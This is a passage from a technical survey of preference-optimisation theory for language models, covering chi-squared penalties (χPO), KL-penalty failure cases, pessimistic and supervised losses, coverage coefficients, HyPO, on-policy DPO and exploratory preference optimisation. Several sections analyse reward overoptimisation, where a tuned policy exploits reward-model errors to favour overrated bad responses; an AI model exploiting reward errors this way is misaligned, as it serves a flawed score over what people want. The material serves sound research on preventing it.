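$$\begin{aligned}V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi) &\le \beta D(\pi)+\epsilon\sqrt{D(\pi)}+\Big[\epsilon\sqrt{D(\hat\pi)}-\beta D(\hat\pi)\Big]\\ &\le \beta D(\pi)+\epsilon\sqrt{D(\pi)}+\frac{\epsilon^2}{4\beta}.\end{aligned}$$

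The bracket is the reward error that optimisation can exploit, minus the penalty for exploiting it. It is a downward-opening parabola in $\sqrt{D(\hat\pi)}$, so it never exceeds its maximum of $\epsilon^2/(4\beta)$, however poorly the data cover $\hat\pi$. Setting $\beta=\epsilon/(2\sqrt{D(\pi)})$ makes the whole bound $2\epsilon\sqrt{D(\pi)}$, which depends only on the coverage of the comparison policy.

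With a KL penalty, the bracket would be $\epsilon\sqrt{D(\hat\pi)}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The earlier policy that gives an almost impossible response 1% of the time has a KL divergence below one nat but a chi-squared divergence of about $10^{39}$. The KL penalty therefore cannot offset the possible error.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues turn this penalty into a variant of DPO called chi-squared preference optimization, or χPO. For a penalty of the form $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})]$, the optimal policy satisfies

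$$r^*(x,y)=\beta f'\Big(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)+\text{a constant for each prompt},$$

as long as it gives every response positive probability. The KL penalty has $f(z)=z\log z$, which leads to DPO. The chi-squared penalty has $f'(z)=z-1$, which is finite at zero, so the optimal policy may give some responses no probability at all, and the equation then fails. Adding a KL penalty to the chi-squared one solves this problem. The sum has $f'(z)=z+\log z$, and the loss becomes

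$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}\Big[\beta\phi\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}\Big)-\beta\phi\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\Big)\Big]\Big)\Big],\qquad \phi(z)=z+\log z.$$

DPO uses the link function $\phi(z) = \log z$. Clipping limits the difference to the range $[-2R, 2R]$, where true rewards lie between 0 and $R$.

The extra $z$ penalizes large density ratios heavily. Ratios average 1 under the reference policy, so for each prompt some response has a ratio of at most 1 and therefore $\phi\le1$. Rewards differ by at most $R$, so the optimal policy's ratio for every response satisfies $\phi(z)\le1+R/\beta$, which implies $z\le1+R/\beta$. With $R=2$ and $\beta=0.1$, this cap is 21, compared with $e^{20}$, about $5\times10^8$, under the KL penalty. In the earlier example, RLHF gave an overrated bad response 69% of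 the time. With the same reward model and $\beta$, the new penalty reduces this to about 0.09%.

The cap also reduces the probability that the policy gives to good responses that are rare. If 1% of the reference policy's responses have a reward of 1 and the rest −1, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ gives good responses nearly always under the KL penalty, but only 18% of the time under the new penalty. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 brings this close to 100%. A value of $\beta$ that suits DPO can therefore keep the χPO policy far too close to the reference policy.

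For the best choice of $\beta$, the guarantee is

$$V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\lesssim V_{\text{imp}}\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_2(\pi)\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $\Pi$ is the set of candidate policies and $V_{\text{imp}}$ bounds the difference between the implicit rewards of any two responses to a prompt. The best $\beta$ depends on $C_2(\pi)$, which the learner does not know. A choice that ignores it replaces $\sqrt{C_2(\pi)}$ with $C_2(\pi)$. The factor $e^{2R}$ comes from the flat ends of the Bradley-Terry curve. With $R=2$, $V_{\text{imp}}=4$, $C_2(\pi)=2$ and a logarithm of 10, the formula requires about 100 million comparisons for a loss of 0.1, leaving out the constant factor.

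The bound $V_{\text{imp}}$ must hold for every candidate policy and every response, including responses missing from the data. Clipping inside the loss does not enforce this, because it affects only the recorded pairs. Huang and colleagues argue that one could discard the policies that violate the bound, but acknowledge that this would require checking every pair of responses. They also analyse an RLHF version, which fits a bounded reward model and then applies a smoothed chi-squared penalty to the policy's own samples. Its guarantee does not require this bound on the policies, but training takes more computation.

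Their experiment compared χPO with DPO on summarising forum posts, using a 1-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o compared each method's summaries with those in the dataset. After one pass through the data at $\beta=0.05$, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the margin of error. After four passes, the figures were 48.0% and 38.0%. At $\beta=0.005$, χPO stayed above 50% throughout, while DPO fell from 14.7% after one pass to 0.5% after four.

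χPO was therefore much more robust to long training and weak regularisation, but not clearly better at the usual settings. The comparison also favoured χPO somewhat, because Huang and colleagues searched over two extra parameters for it. According to the settings they list, five of the six χPO results used a weaker penalty, with $z^{1/4}$ in place of $z$ in the link function, because this was easier to optimise.

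### How a KL penalty fails

Huang and colleagues also prove a negative result for the KL penalty. Their construction has two equally common prompts and four responses, and the learner knows that one of two reward functions is correct:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward, prompt 1 | Reward, prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_0$ | 1/2 | $\zeta$ | 1/2 |
| $y_1$ | $1/(2n)$ | 0 | 1 or 0 |
| $y_2$ | $1/(2n)$ | 0 | 0 or 1 |
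| $y_3$ | the rest | 0 | 0 |

For the second prompt, exactly one of $y_1$ and $y_2$ is good. In about 37% of datasets with $n$ comparisons, neither appears with that prompt, so the learner may choose the wrong reward function. The policy that always gives $y_0$ has a density ratio of only 2, so a method that works under single-policy coverage should do nearly as well as that policy.

With a small $\beta$, the KL-penalised policy often gives the overrated response to the second prompt. With a larger $\beta$, it hardly distinguishes $y_0$ from the worse responses to the first prompt, because the reward difference $\zeta=\log2/(2\log n)$ is small. For $n=10{,}000$, the best $\beta$ is about 0.11, which gives a loss of about 0.013 when the learner has the wrong reward function. The chi-squared policy with the same reward function loses about 0.0025 at $\beta=0.01$. For $n=10^8$, the KL-penalised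 policy still loses about 0.004 at its best $\beta$, while the chi-squared policy loses less than 0.00001 at $\beta=0.0001$. In this construction, the KL-penalised policy's loss falls no faster than $1/\log n$.

The result applies to RLHF and to DPO restricted to the policies that are optimal for these reward functions. It therefore supports the conjecture of Song and colleagues that RLHF with a KL penalty cannot succeed under single-policy coverage. If the learner uses the maximum-likelihood reward and success is measured by $V$, the result rules out an error bound that depends only on the comparison policy's coverage and shrinks as a power of $n$.

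This result does not completely settle the conjecture, because the loss still tends to zero, though very slowly, and because Song and colleagues measure success by the penalised objective $J$ at a fixed $\beta$. For that objective, the guarantee of Wu and colleagues holds without pessimism but contains a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the construction above, $\beta$ has to be near $1/\log n$, so this factor is about $n$ and cancels the benefit of more data.

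### A supervised loss as pessimism

Developers often add a supervised loss to DPO, which raises the probability of chosen responses such as the preferred ones in the dataset. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, show that this loss can come from a pessimistic objective. They begin with a learner that solves

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \Big\{\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_\nu[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)+\mathcal{L}(r)\Big\},$$

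where $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the reward-model loss on the comparisons and $\alpha>0$ sets the degree of pessimism. The minimum selects a reward function that fits the comparisons but gives the policy little advantage over responses from $\nu$. If the data cover a comparison policy with coefficient $C$, the loss relative to it is at most of order $C^2\sqrt{\mathcal{N}/n}$, where $\mathcal{N}$ measures the complexity of the reward class.

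The next step swaps the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed $r$, the best policy is $\pi_r\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and the maximum of $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the average of $\beta\log Z$ over prompts. Since $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$, subtracting $\mathbb{E}_\nu[r]$ cancels $\beta\log Z$ and leaves

$$\min_{\pi_r}\ \Big\{\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_r)-\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[\log\pi_r(y\mid x)]\Big\}+\text{constant}.$$

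The second term is the supervised loss on responses from $\nu$. Liu and colleagues call the method regularized preference optimization and report that it improved on DPO in tests with two series of 7-billion-parameter chat models. They note that changing $\beta$ in DPO only rescales each example's gradient, whereas the supervised term also changes the gradient's direction.

In the three-response counterexample to DPO, every policy of the form $(0.731a,\,0.269a,\,1-a)$ minimised the DPO loss. A small supervised term on the first two responses favours values of $a$ close to 1, so little probability goes to the unseen third response.

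The swap is valid if the reward class is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of two of its members. Classes of neural networks generally are not convex, and Huang and colleagues show that without convexity the method fails on their two-prompt construction for every $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In the original objective, the policy must do well under both reward functions, so it outputs $y_0$. After the swap, the learner first picks one reward function and then the best policy for it. The supervised loss cannot prevent a wrong pick, because the two resulting policies are mirror images that give the reference policy's responses the same average log-probability. If the class also contained the average of the two reward functions, in which $y_1$ and $y_2$ both have a reward of 1/2 for the second prompt, the learner could pick that average, which gives no reason to favour either response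 over $y_0$.

### Faster rates for the penalised objective

A KL penalty can work under single-policy coverage if the reward estimate is pessimistic. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) subtract an uncertainty bonus from the estimated reward to get $\hat r$, then return the policy $\hat\pi\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\hat r/\beta}$. The number of samples needed for a loss of $\varepsilon$ in $J$ is then proportional to $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$, instead of the usual $1/\varepsilon^2$.

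The proof starts from the earlier inequality $J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\mathbb{E}_{\pi_f}[g^2]/\beta$, where $\pi_f$ is the optimal policy for a reward function between $r^*$ and $\hat r$. Without pessimism, the data have to cover $\pi_f$. With pessimism, $g=\hat r-r^*$ is never positive. Let $\pi_t$ be the optimal policy for the reward $r^*+tg$. For a single prompt, differentiating with respect to $t$ gives

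$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[g^2]=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[g^3]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[g^2]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[g]\Big)\le0.$$

The bracketed expression is the covariance of $g^2$ and $g$, which cannot be positive because $g^2$ falls as $g$ rises towards zero. The mean squared error is therefore largest at $t=0$, where the policy is $\pi^*$, so the data need to cover only $\pi^*$. Zhao and colleagues also prove that some problems require a number of samples proportional to the density-ratio coefficient $C^*$ of the optimal policy, and extend their results to preference pairs. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) obtains the same dependence on $\varepsilon$ for a forward-KL penalty.

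Zhao and colleagues find that with a chi-squared penalty, the number of samples needed does not depend on coverage, even without pessimism. They measure loss in the chi-squared objective, whose optimal policy stays close to the reference policy. If the goal is a high true reward, coverage matters again through the term $\beta D(\pi)$ in the earlier bound.

For problems with $S$ contexts and $A$ actions, Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, determine the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. The loss in $J$ is of order

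$$\min\Big\{\frac{SAC^*}{\beta n},\ \sqrt{\frac{SAC^*}{n}}\Big\}.$$

Suppose $SAC^*=1{,}000$ and $n$ is 10 million. At $\beta=0.1$, the first expression is 0.001 and the second is 0.01, so the penalty makes learning much faster. Below $\beta=0.01$, the second expression is smaller and the penalty no longer helps. The bound for Wu and colleagues' greedy method has an extra factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. The formula is useless when each action is a whole response from a language model, because there are too many possible actions. The version for general reward classes avoids this problem, but it needs an uncertainty bonus for each response, which neural networks can only approximate.

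### Loss curvature and coverage

Standard offline losses can also succeed under coverage of a single policy, if the log-probabilities of all candidate policies are bounded. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, prove this for a family of losses that includes those of DPO and IPO. They bound the KL divergence from a benchmark policy to the learned policy. The benchmark is the policy that fits the true preference probabilities for every pair, which for DPO under the Bradley-Terry model is $\pi^*$. The curvature of the loss determines how large the error in reward differences can be when the training loss is close to its minimum. The coverage coefficient then converts that error on the data into an error under the benchmark policy. Halving the curvature therefore has roughly the same effect on the main term of the bound as doubling the coverage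 coefficient.

DPO's logistic loss flattens as the implicit reward gap grows, while IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. Agarwal and colleagues tested both on summarisation with a 770-million-parameter model, using Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge. DPO peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, whereas IPO improved at a similar rate and stayed stable. By the end, the average gap in log-ratios between the two responses in a pair was about 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO. At DPO's $\beta$ of 0.1, a gap of 73 gives a curvature of about $e^{-7.3}$, or 0.0007, compared with 2 for the squared loss.

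Both methods used the same data, so the experiment supports the role of curvature but does not test coverage. The theorem does not contradict the earlier counterexamples to DPO and IPO, because bounded log-probabilities rule out a reference policy that assigns zero probability to some response.

### The methods compared

The table leaves out logarithms and the complexity of the reward or policy class.

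| Method | Coverage needed | Loss after $n$ samples | Practicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic reward estimation | One comparison policy, relative to $\nu$ | $1/\sqrt n$ in true reward | Requires the worst plausible reward function for every policy |
| χPO | Second moment for one comparison policy; bounded implicit rewards | $1/\sqrt n$ in true reward | Small change to DPO, but can be unstable |
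| RLHF with a chi-squared penalty | Second moment for one comparison policy | $1/\sqrt n$ in true reward, given enough prompts | Needs a reward model and new samples from the policy |
| DPO with a supervised loss | One comparison policy, and a convex reward class | $1/\sqrt n$ in true reward | One extra term; no such guarantee for neural networks |
| KL penalty with a pessimistic reward | The optimal policy for $J$ | $1/(\beta n)$ in $J$ | Needs an uncertainty estimate for each response |
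| KL penalty without pessimism | No separate condition; the penalty caps the density ratio | $e^{1/\beta}/(\beta n)$ in $J$ | Standard RLHF |
| DPO or IPO with bounded log-probabilities | The benchmark policy | Depends on the training loss and its curvature | Standard, but training does not enforce the bound |

All these guarantees assume that each response has a score that explains people's preferences. Without this assumption, a natural goal is the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is then not enough for any algorithm, however many comparisons it has.

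Suppose the data compare only responses A and B, and people choose each half the time. In one world, people prefer A to a third response C 75% of the time and always prefer C to B. In another, A and B swap roles. The best policy always gives A in the first world and B in the second, with a density ratio of 2 in both. The data are the same in both worlds, so any policy the learner returns will lose to some response at least 58% of the time in one of them. The Bradley-Terry model excludes both worlds because it requires A and B, which tie, to do equally well against C.

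## Improving coverage by sampling new responses

The density ratio compares the tuned policy with the data, so training can lower it by changing either the policy or the data. New responses without labels give no information about reward, but they show how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, and training can then pull the policy back. Adding labeled responses brings the data closer to the responses the policy now produces.

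### A penalty on unlabelled samples

Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) is the practical version that Song and colleagues give of their idealised DPO, which discards policies with too high a reverse KL. It replaces the fixed limit with a penalty, and the developer tunes its weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Each training step computes the DPO loss on a batch of old preference pairs. The current model then writes new responses to a batch of prompts, and the algorithm uses them to estimate the gradient of the penalty:

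$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big].$$

The log-ratio acts as a fixed weight here because its derivative averages to zero. If the model is $e^5$ times as likely as the reference policy to give a response, the weight is 5 and the step lowers that response's probability. The step requires no reward model or human judgement.

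In the three-response counterexample to DPO, any probability on the unseen response makes the penalty infinite, so the HyPO optimum gives that response zero probability. The extra penalty also makes the optimum slightly worse, because DPO's $\beta$ already accounts for the KL term in $J$ and HyPO penalises it a second time. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and every pair comparing $y_1$ with $y_2$, the optimum produces $y_1$ 71% of the time instead of 73%.

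Song and colleagues tested HyPO on summarising forum posts, with two sizes of the Pythia language model and GPT-4 as the judge. The figures are averages over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Model | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% (2.5) | 44.9 (1.3) |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% (2.4) | 27.1 (2.3) |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% (0.4) | 69.0 (3.1) |
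| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% (1.9) | 49.0 (4.2) |

The gain in win rate is about two standard errors for the smaller model and more than five for the larger one. HyPO also kept the reverse KL lower than DPO did when both made five passes over the data. Its win rates were still below those published for PPO on the same task. HyPO needs less memory than PPO because it has no reward model or value network, but generating responses makes each step slower than a DPO step.

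In a second test, they tuned the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model, on a public preference dataset. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the original model had a length-corrected win rate of 26.0%. This rose to 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the average score fell from 8.10 to 7.75 after DPO, but only to 8.09 after HyPO.

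The lower KL is direct evidence that the penalty keeps the trained policy closer to the reference policy. The higher win rates are harder to attribute to coverage, because the main results compare HyPO with only one DPO setting per model. A larger $\beta$ would also have kept DPO closer to the reference policy and might have produced some of the same gain.

### Why a rough first estimate helps

Collecting new labels can reduce the amount of data needed by far more. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives A 99.9% of the time. If B's reward is 0.69 higher, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ gives each response about half the time.

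If all pairs come from the reference policy, only 0.2% of them compare A with B, and the rest compare a response with itself. Estimating the reward difference with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 45,000 comparisons of A with B, or about 22 million pairs in total.

Suppose the learner instead collects its pairs in two rounds. A first round of 100,000 pairs contains about 200 useful comparisons, which gives a standard error of 0.15. Dividing by $\beta$ gives an error of 1.5 in the log-odds of B. If the estimate is within one standard error of the truth, the updated policy produces B between 18% and 82% of the time, and at least 30% of its pairs compare A with B. A second round of 150,000 pairs provides the 45,000 useful comparisons. The total is 250,000 pairs, about 90 times fewer than a single round would need, because the first estimate only had to be accurate enough for the policy to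 sample B often.

### The coverage improvement principle

Kim and colleagues call this effect the coverage improvement principle and prove it for on-policy DPO. In each round, the current policy generates $n$ pairs of responses, an annotator labels them, and DPO fits a new policy to those pairs. The reference policy in the loss stays the same throughout.

The policies have the form $\pi_\theta \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\theta^\top\phi}$, and the optimal policy's parameters $\theta^*$ are within $R$ of the reference policy's parameters. Let $C(r)$ be the optimal policy's largest coverage coefficient, based on feature differences within a prompt, when the data come from a policy whose parameters are within $r$ of $\theta^*$. $C(r)$ equals 1 at $r=0$ and never exceeds $e^{2r}$. It concerns policies near the optimum that might generate the data, whereas local KL-ball coverage concerns policies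 near the reference policy that the learner might return.

Suppose the current policy $\hat\pi_k$ is within $r_k$ of the optimum. Let $\Delta$ be the parameter error after the next update, and let $v$ be the smallest variance of the features in any direction under the optimal policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms,

$$v\,\|\Delta\|^2 \;\le\; \Delta^\top\mathbb{V}(\pi^*)\Delta \;\le\; C(r_k)\,\Delta^\top\mathbb{V}(\hat\pi_k)\Delta \;\lesssim\; \frac{C(r_k)}{\beta^2 n}.$$

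The first inequality is the definition of $v$, and the second is the definition of coverage. The last is ordinary statistics. DPO learns the reward differences on its own training pairs with a mean squared error proportional to $1/n$, and the implicit reward is $\beta\theta^\top\phi$ up to a constant for each prompt, so the error in $\theta$ gains a factor of $1/\beta^2$. The new radius therefore satisfies

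$$r_{k+1}^2 = \frac{A\,C(r_k)}{n},$$

where $A$ collects everything that stays the same from round to round.

If the first batch is large enough to shrink the radius, the next batch comes from a policy with a smaller $C(r)$, and the same number of pairs then shrinks the radius further. The process stops when $C(r)$ is close to 1 and the radius is about $\sqrt{A/n}$. Kim and colleagues prove that each round before then shrinks the radius by at least a constant factor. The proof requires $C(r)$ to grow in a regular way, but any suitable upper bound on $C(r)$, such as $e^{2r}$, can replace it.

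### The cost of staying offline

Kim and colleagues also prove that any method using only labelled pairs from the reference policy needs, in the worst case, at least about $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ pairs to reach a parameter error of $\varepsilon$. The proof uses the earlier problem with a nearly uniform target policy. The reference policy almost always gives the same response, so useful comparisons are rare at every stage of learning.

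If $\beta$ is about $1/R$, which keeps the range of rewards fixed, on-policy DPO needs about the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C(R)\log(R/\varepsilon)$ pairs. Poor coverage increases the number of pairs that both kinds of learner need, but this increase grows faster for the offline learner as the required precision rises.

Take a coverage coefficient of 1,000, a radius of 3.5 and a target error of 0.01. (A radius of 3 would be too small, because $e^{2r}$ would cap the coefficient at 403.) With constants and logarithms dropped, the offline bound is $1{,}000/0.01^2 = 10^7$ pairs, and the on-policy requirement is $3.5^2/0.01^2$, or about $10^5$. The table follows the recursion with $A = R^2$ and 122,500 pairs per round, assuming that $C(r)$ grows exponentially from 1 to 1,000:

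| Round | Radius before | Coverage coefficient | Radius after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 1,000 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 1.9 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 1.03 | 0.010 |

Nearly all the improvement in coverage comes from the first round, and later rounds mostly add precision. Kim and colleagues show that if $C(r)$ grows faster than $r^2$, the intermediate batches can be much smaller, so the total is about the size of the first and last batches combined.

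The constants in their theorem are much less favourable. With ten features and the most favourable $v$, about 1/10, they multiply the on-policy requirement by roughly 280,000, before including the logarithm. The theorem establishes how the requirement scales with coverage and precision, but it does not prove a hundredfold saving at these values.

It also assumes that the optimal policy belongs to the log-linear class and that the labels exactly follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities for the true reward. In practice, another model usually provides the labels, so repeated rounds bring the policy closer to that model's preferences, including its mistakes.

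### Choosing the responses in advance

The first batch has to be large only because its responses come from the reference policy. Kim and colleagues therefore propose drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to be informative about every response.

The design comes from a classical theorem in statistics. For any set of feature vectors that spans $d$ dimensions, some distribution over them has a second-moment matrix $M$ for which

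$$\phi^\top M^{-1}\phi \le d$$

for every vector $\phi$ in the set. No prediction from data with this distribution can then have a very large error. Comparisons reveal only feature differences within a prompt, so Kim and colleagues first find a design over responses for each prompt, with the features centred on their mean. They then choose how often to use each prompt. The combined design gives a bound of $d^2$ instead of $d$.

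In the earlier example with features $(1,0)$, $(½,½)$ and $(0,1)$, the design samples the first and last responses half the time each. It never samples the middle one, because comparisons with it would be less informative.

Two rounds are enough. The designed half of the first batch makes the first estimate reasonably accurate for every response, which ensures that the new policy covers the optimal one. Samples from the new policy then make the second estimate accurate for the responses that the optimal policy gives. Each round needs about $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, where $\varepsilon$ now measures the error averaged over the optimal policy's responses. This number does not depend on the coverage coefficient or $v$. An earlier algorithm by Xiong and colleagues (2024) uses batches of order $d/\varepsilon^2$ but, according to Kim and colleagues, needs about $d$ rounds and a new exploration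 policy after each one.

The design is hard to compute for a language model because it requires a search over all possible responses to every prompt. The design may also include responses that no sensible model would write. Kim and colleagues leave open whether one can avoid solving a separate problem for each prompt.

### Experiments with on-policy labels

Kim and colleagues tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts from a public dataset and used a reward model to label the responses. Besides DPO, they tested methods that fit the differences between reward scores without turning them into random preferences. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the original model scored 32.0%. The offline runs used three passes over the data for the first two methods and five for REBEL.

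| Method | Offline | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 | – | – |
| Preference distillation | 36.5 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 44.0 | – | – |
| REBEL | 33.9 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| REBEL with corrected rewards | – | 39.0 | 42.2 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 44.1 |

On-policy DPO started behind offline DPO and finished about four points ahead. In a smaller summarisation test, averaged over five runs, on-policy DPO improved quickly, while offline DPO levelled off early and then declined.

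These results fit the theory but do not isolate the effect of coverage. In the summarisation test, the offline runs reused the pairs from the first round, while the on-policy runs received newly labelled pairs in every round. The on-policy runs therefore had up to five times as many labels, as well as better-placed ones. A control that drew the same number of new pairs from the original model would separate the effect of coverage from the effect of having more labels.

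REBEL declines for a different reason. It measures its KL penalty from the previous round's policy instead of the original reference policy. If every round reaches its optimum, the policy after $K$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{K\hat r/\beta}$. Three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ therefore have the same optimum as one round at $\beta = 0.033$, and further rounds concentrate the policy on the responses with the highest scores. Kim and colleagues corrected this by subtracting part of the reward already incorporated into the policy. With this change, the win rate rose in all five rounds.

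Fitting reward differences also has a theoretical advantage. The scores have no sampling noise, so the error can fall in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, though not below the error of the reward model.

### Coverability

On-policy DPO tries a new response only if the current policy happens to produce it. An algorithm that explores deliberately looks for responses or actions it knows little about. Coverability, the smallest achievable concentrability coefficient, determines how hard this is in reinforcement learning:

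$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_\mu\,\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\,\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} = \sum_{s,a}\max_{\pi\in\Pi}d^\pi(s,a).$$

The coefficient cannot be smaller than the sum, as the tree example showed. It equals the sum when the data distribution gives each pair a probability proportional to the highest probability with which any policy reaches that pair. In problems with a fixed number of steps, the formula applies to each step separately, and $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the largest of the results.

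Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, show how an online learner can exploit low coverability, using an existing algorithm called GOLF. Before each run, it keeps all the Q-functions that are consistent with the data so far, picks the one that promises the highest reward, and follows its greedy policy. This is optimism, the opposite of the pessimism that works offline. An overestimate misleads an offline learner for good, but an online learner acts on it and collects the data that correct it. Over $T$ runs of $H$ steps, with the total reward of each run between 0 and 1, GOLF loses at most about

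$$H\sqrt{C_{\text{cov}}\,T\log|\mathcal{F}|}$$

in total compared with the optimal policy, leaving out other logarithms. The loss per run therefore falls as $1/\sqrt T$. The proof assumes completeness.

Coverability limits how often the learner can visit new state-action pairs. Let $\mu^*$ be the ideal data distribution, and call a pair new until past policies' probabilities of visiting it sum to $C_{\text{cov}}\,\mu^*(s,a)$. One more policy can add at most the same amount, so the expected number of visits to a pair while it is new is at most $2C_{\text{cov}}\,\mu^*(s,a)$. Summing over all pairs gives at most $2C_{\text{cov}}$ expected visits to new pairs per step of the run, regardless of the number of states. Once a pair is no longer new, the earlier data cover it well enough for the usual density-ratio argument to apply.

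Single-policy coverage is enough offline, but a single-policy version of coverability would not measure how hard exploration is. It would be the smallest coefficient with which any distribution covers the optimal policy. The optimal policy's own occupancy always covers it with a coefficient of exactly 1, so single-policy coverability is 1 in every environment. This includes the tree with a million leaves, where finding the best leaf takes on the order of a million runs.

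A version of the coefficient that counts only Bellman errors the function class can make also does not guarantee efficient online learning, though it does for offline learning. Xie and colleagues construct environments with two actions and a complete function class in which this coefficient is at most $C$, but any online learner needs a number of runs that grows exponentially in $C$ or in the horizon, unless the number of states is smaller.

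### When sampling from the current policy fails

In *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024), Xie, Foster and colleagues apply these ideas to language models. They begin with an example where on-policy DPO learns nothing. Response A has reward 1, response B has reward 1/2, and the reference policy generates A with probability only $e^{-1/(8\beta)}$. Both responses in a pair are then almost always B. Comparing B with itself gives the same DPO loss for every policy, so the learner can stay at the reference policy.

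They prove that for $\beta$ below about 0.087, this can continue for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds of one pair each, which is about 134,000 rounds at $\beta = 0.01$. The probability of this does not shrink as $\beta$ does, and the policy's value of $J$ stays at least 1/8 below the optimum throughout. The theorem does not apply at $\beta = 0.1$.

The theorem covers online DPO, and its proof extends to offline DPO and to iterative DPO, which uses larger batches. Kim and colleagues describe the theorem as a limit on any learner, online or offline, that starts from the reference policy. That is too broad, because their own optimal-design method avoids this limit, as does the algorithm that Xie and colleagues propose alongside the theorem.

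### Exploratory preference optimization

That algorithm, exploratory preference optimization (XPO), generates one response from the current policy and another, $\tilde y$, from the reference policy. After labelling the pair, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i),$$

where the DPO loss is a sum over all pairs so far and $\alpha>0$ sets the strength of exploration. The new term lowers the probability of responses from the reference policy, which leaves more for other responses. In the example, a long run of comparisons of B with itself leaves the DPO loss flat, so the extra term decides the outcome and moves the policy towards A.

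The formula behind DPO explains why the term works as optimism. If a policy is optimal for the reward $\hat r$, then $\beta\log\pi(\tilde y\mid x)$ equals $\hat r(x,\tilde y) - \beta\log\hat Z(x)$ plus a term that does not depend on the policy. Here $\beta\log\hat Z(x)$ is the highest penalised reward that any policy could achieve if $\hat r$ were correct. Making $\log\pi(\tilde y\mid x)$ small therefore favours reward functions for which this highest penalised reward is much larger than the reward of $\tilde y$. The supervised loss that Liu and colleagues derived from pessimism has the same form with the opposite sign.

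To reach an error of $\varepsilon$ in $J$, XPO needs a number of labelled pairs proportional to $C_{\text{cov}}/\varepsilon^2$, with no separate factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. Here the coverability $C_{\text{cov}}$ is defined over whole responses and the policies in the chosen class. With 50 candidate policies it is at most 50, however long the responses are, because the highest probability for each response is at most the sum of the 50 policies' probabilities for it, and each policy's probabilities add up to 1. In the example with A and B it is at most 2. If the class contains all possible policies, coverability equals the number of possible responses, so the guarantee helps only when the candidate policies overlap or are few. The proof also requires the class to contain the optimal policy and the implicit rewards to be bounded.

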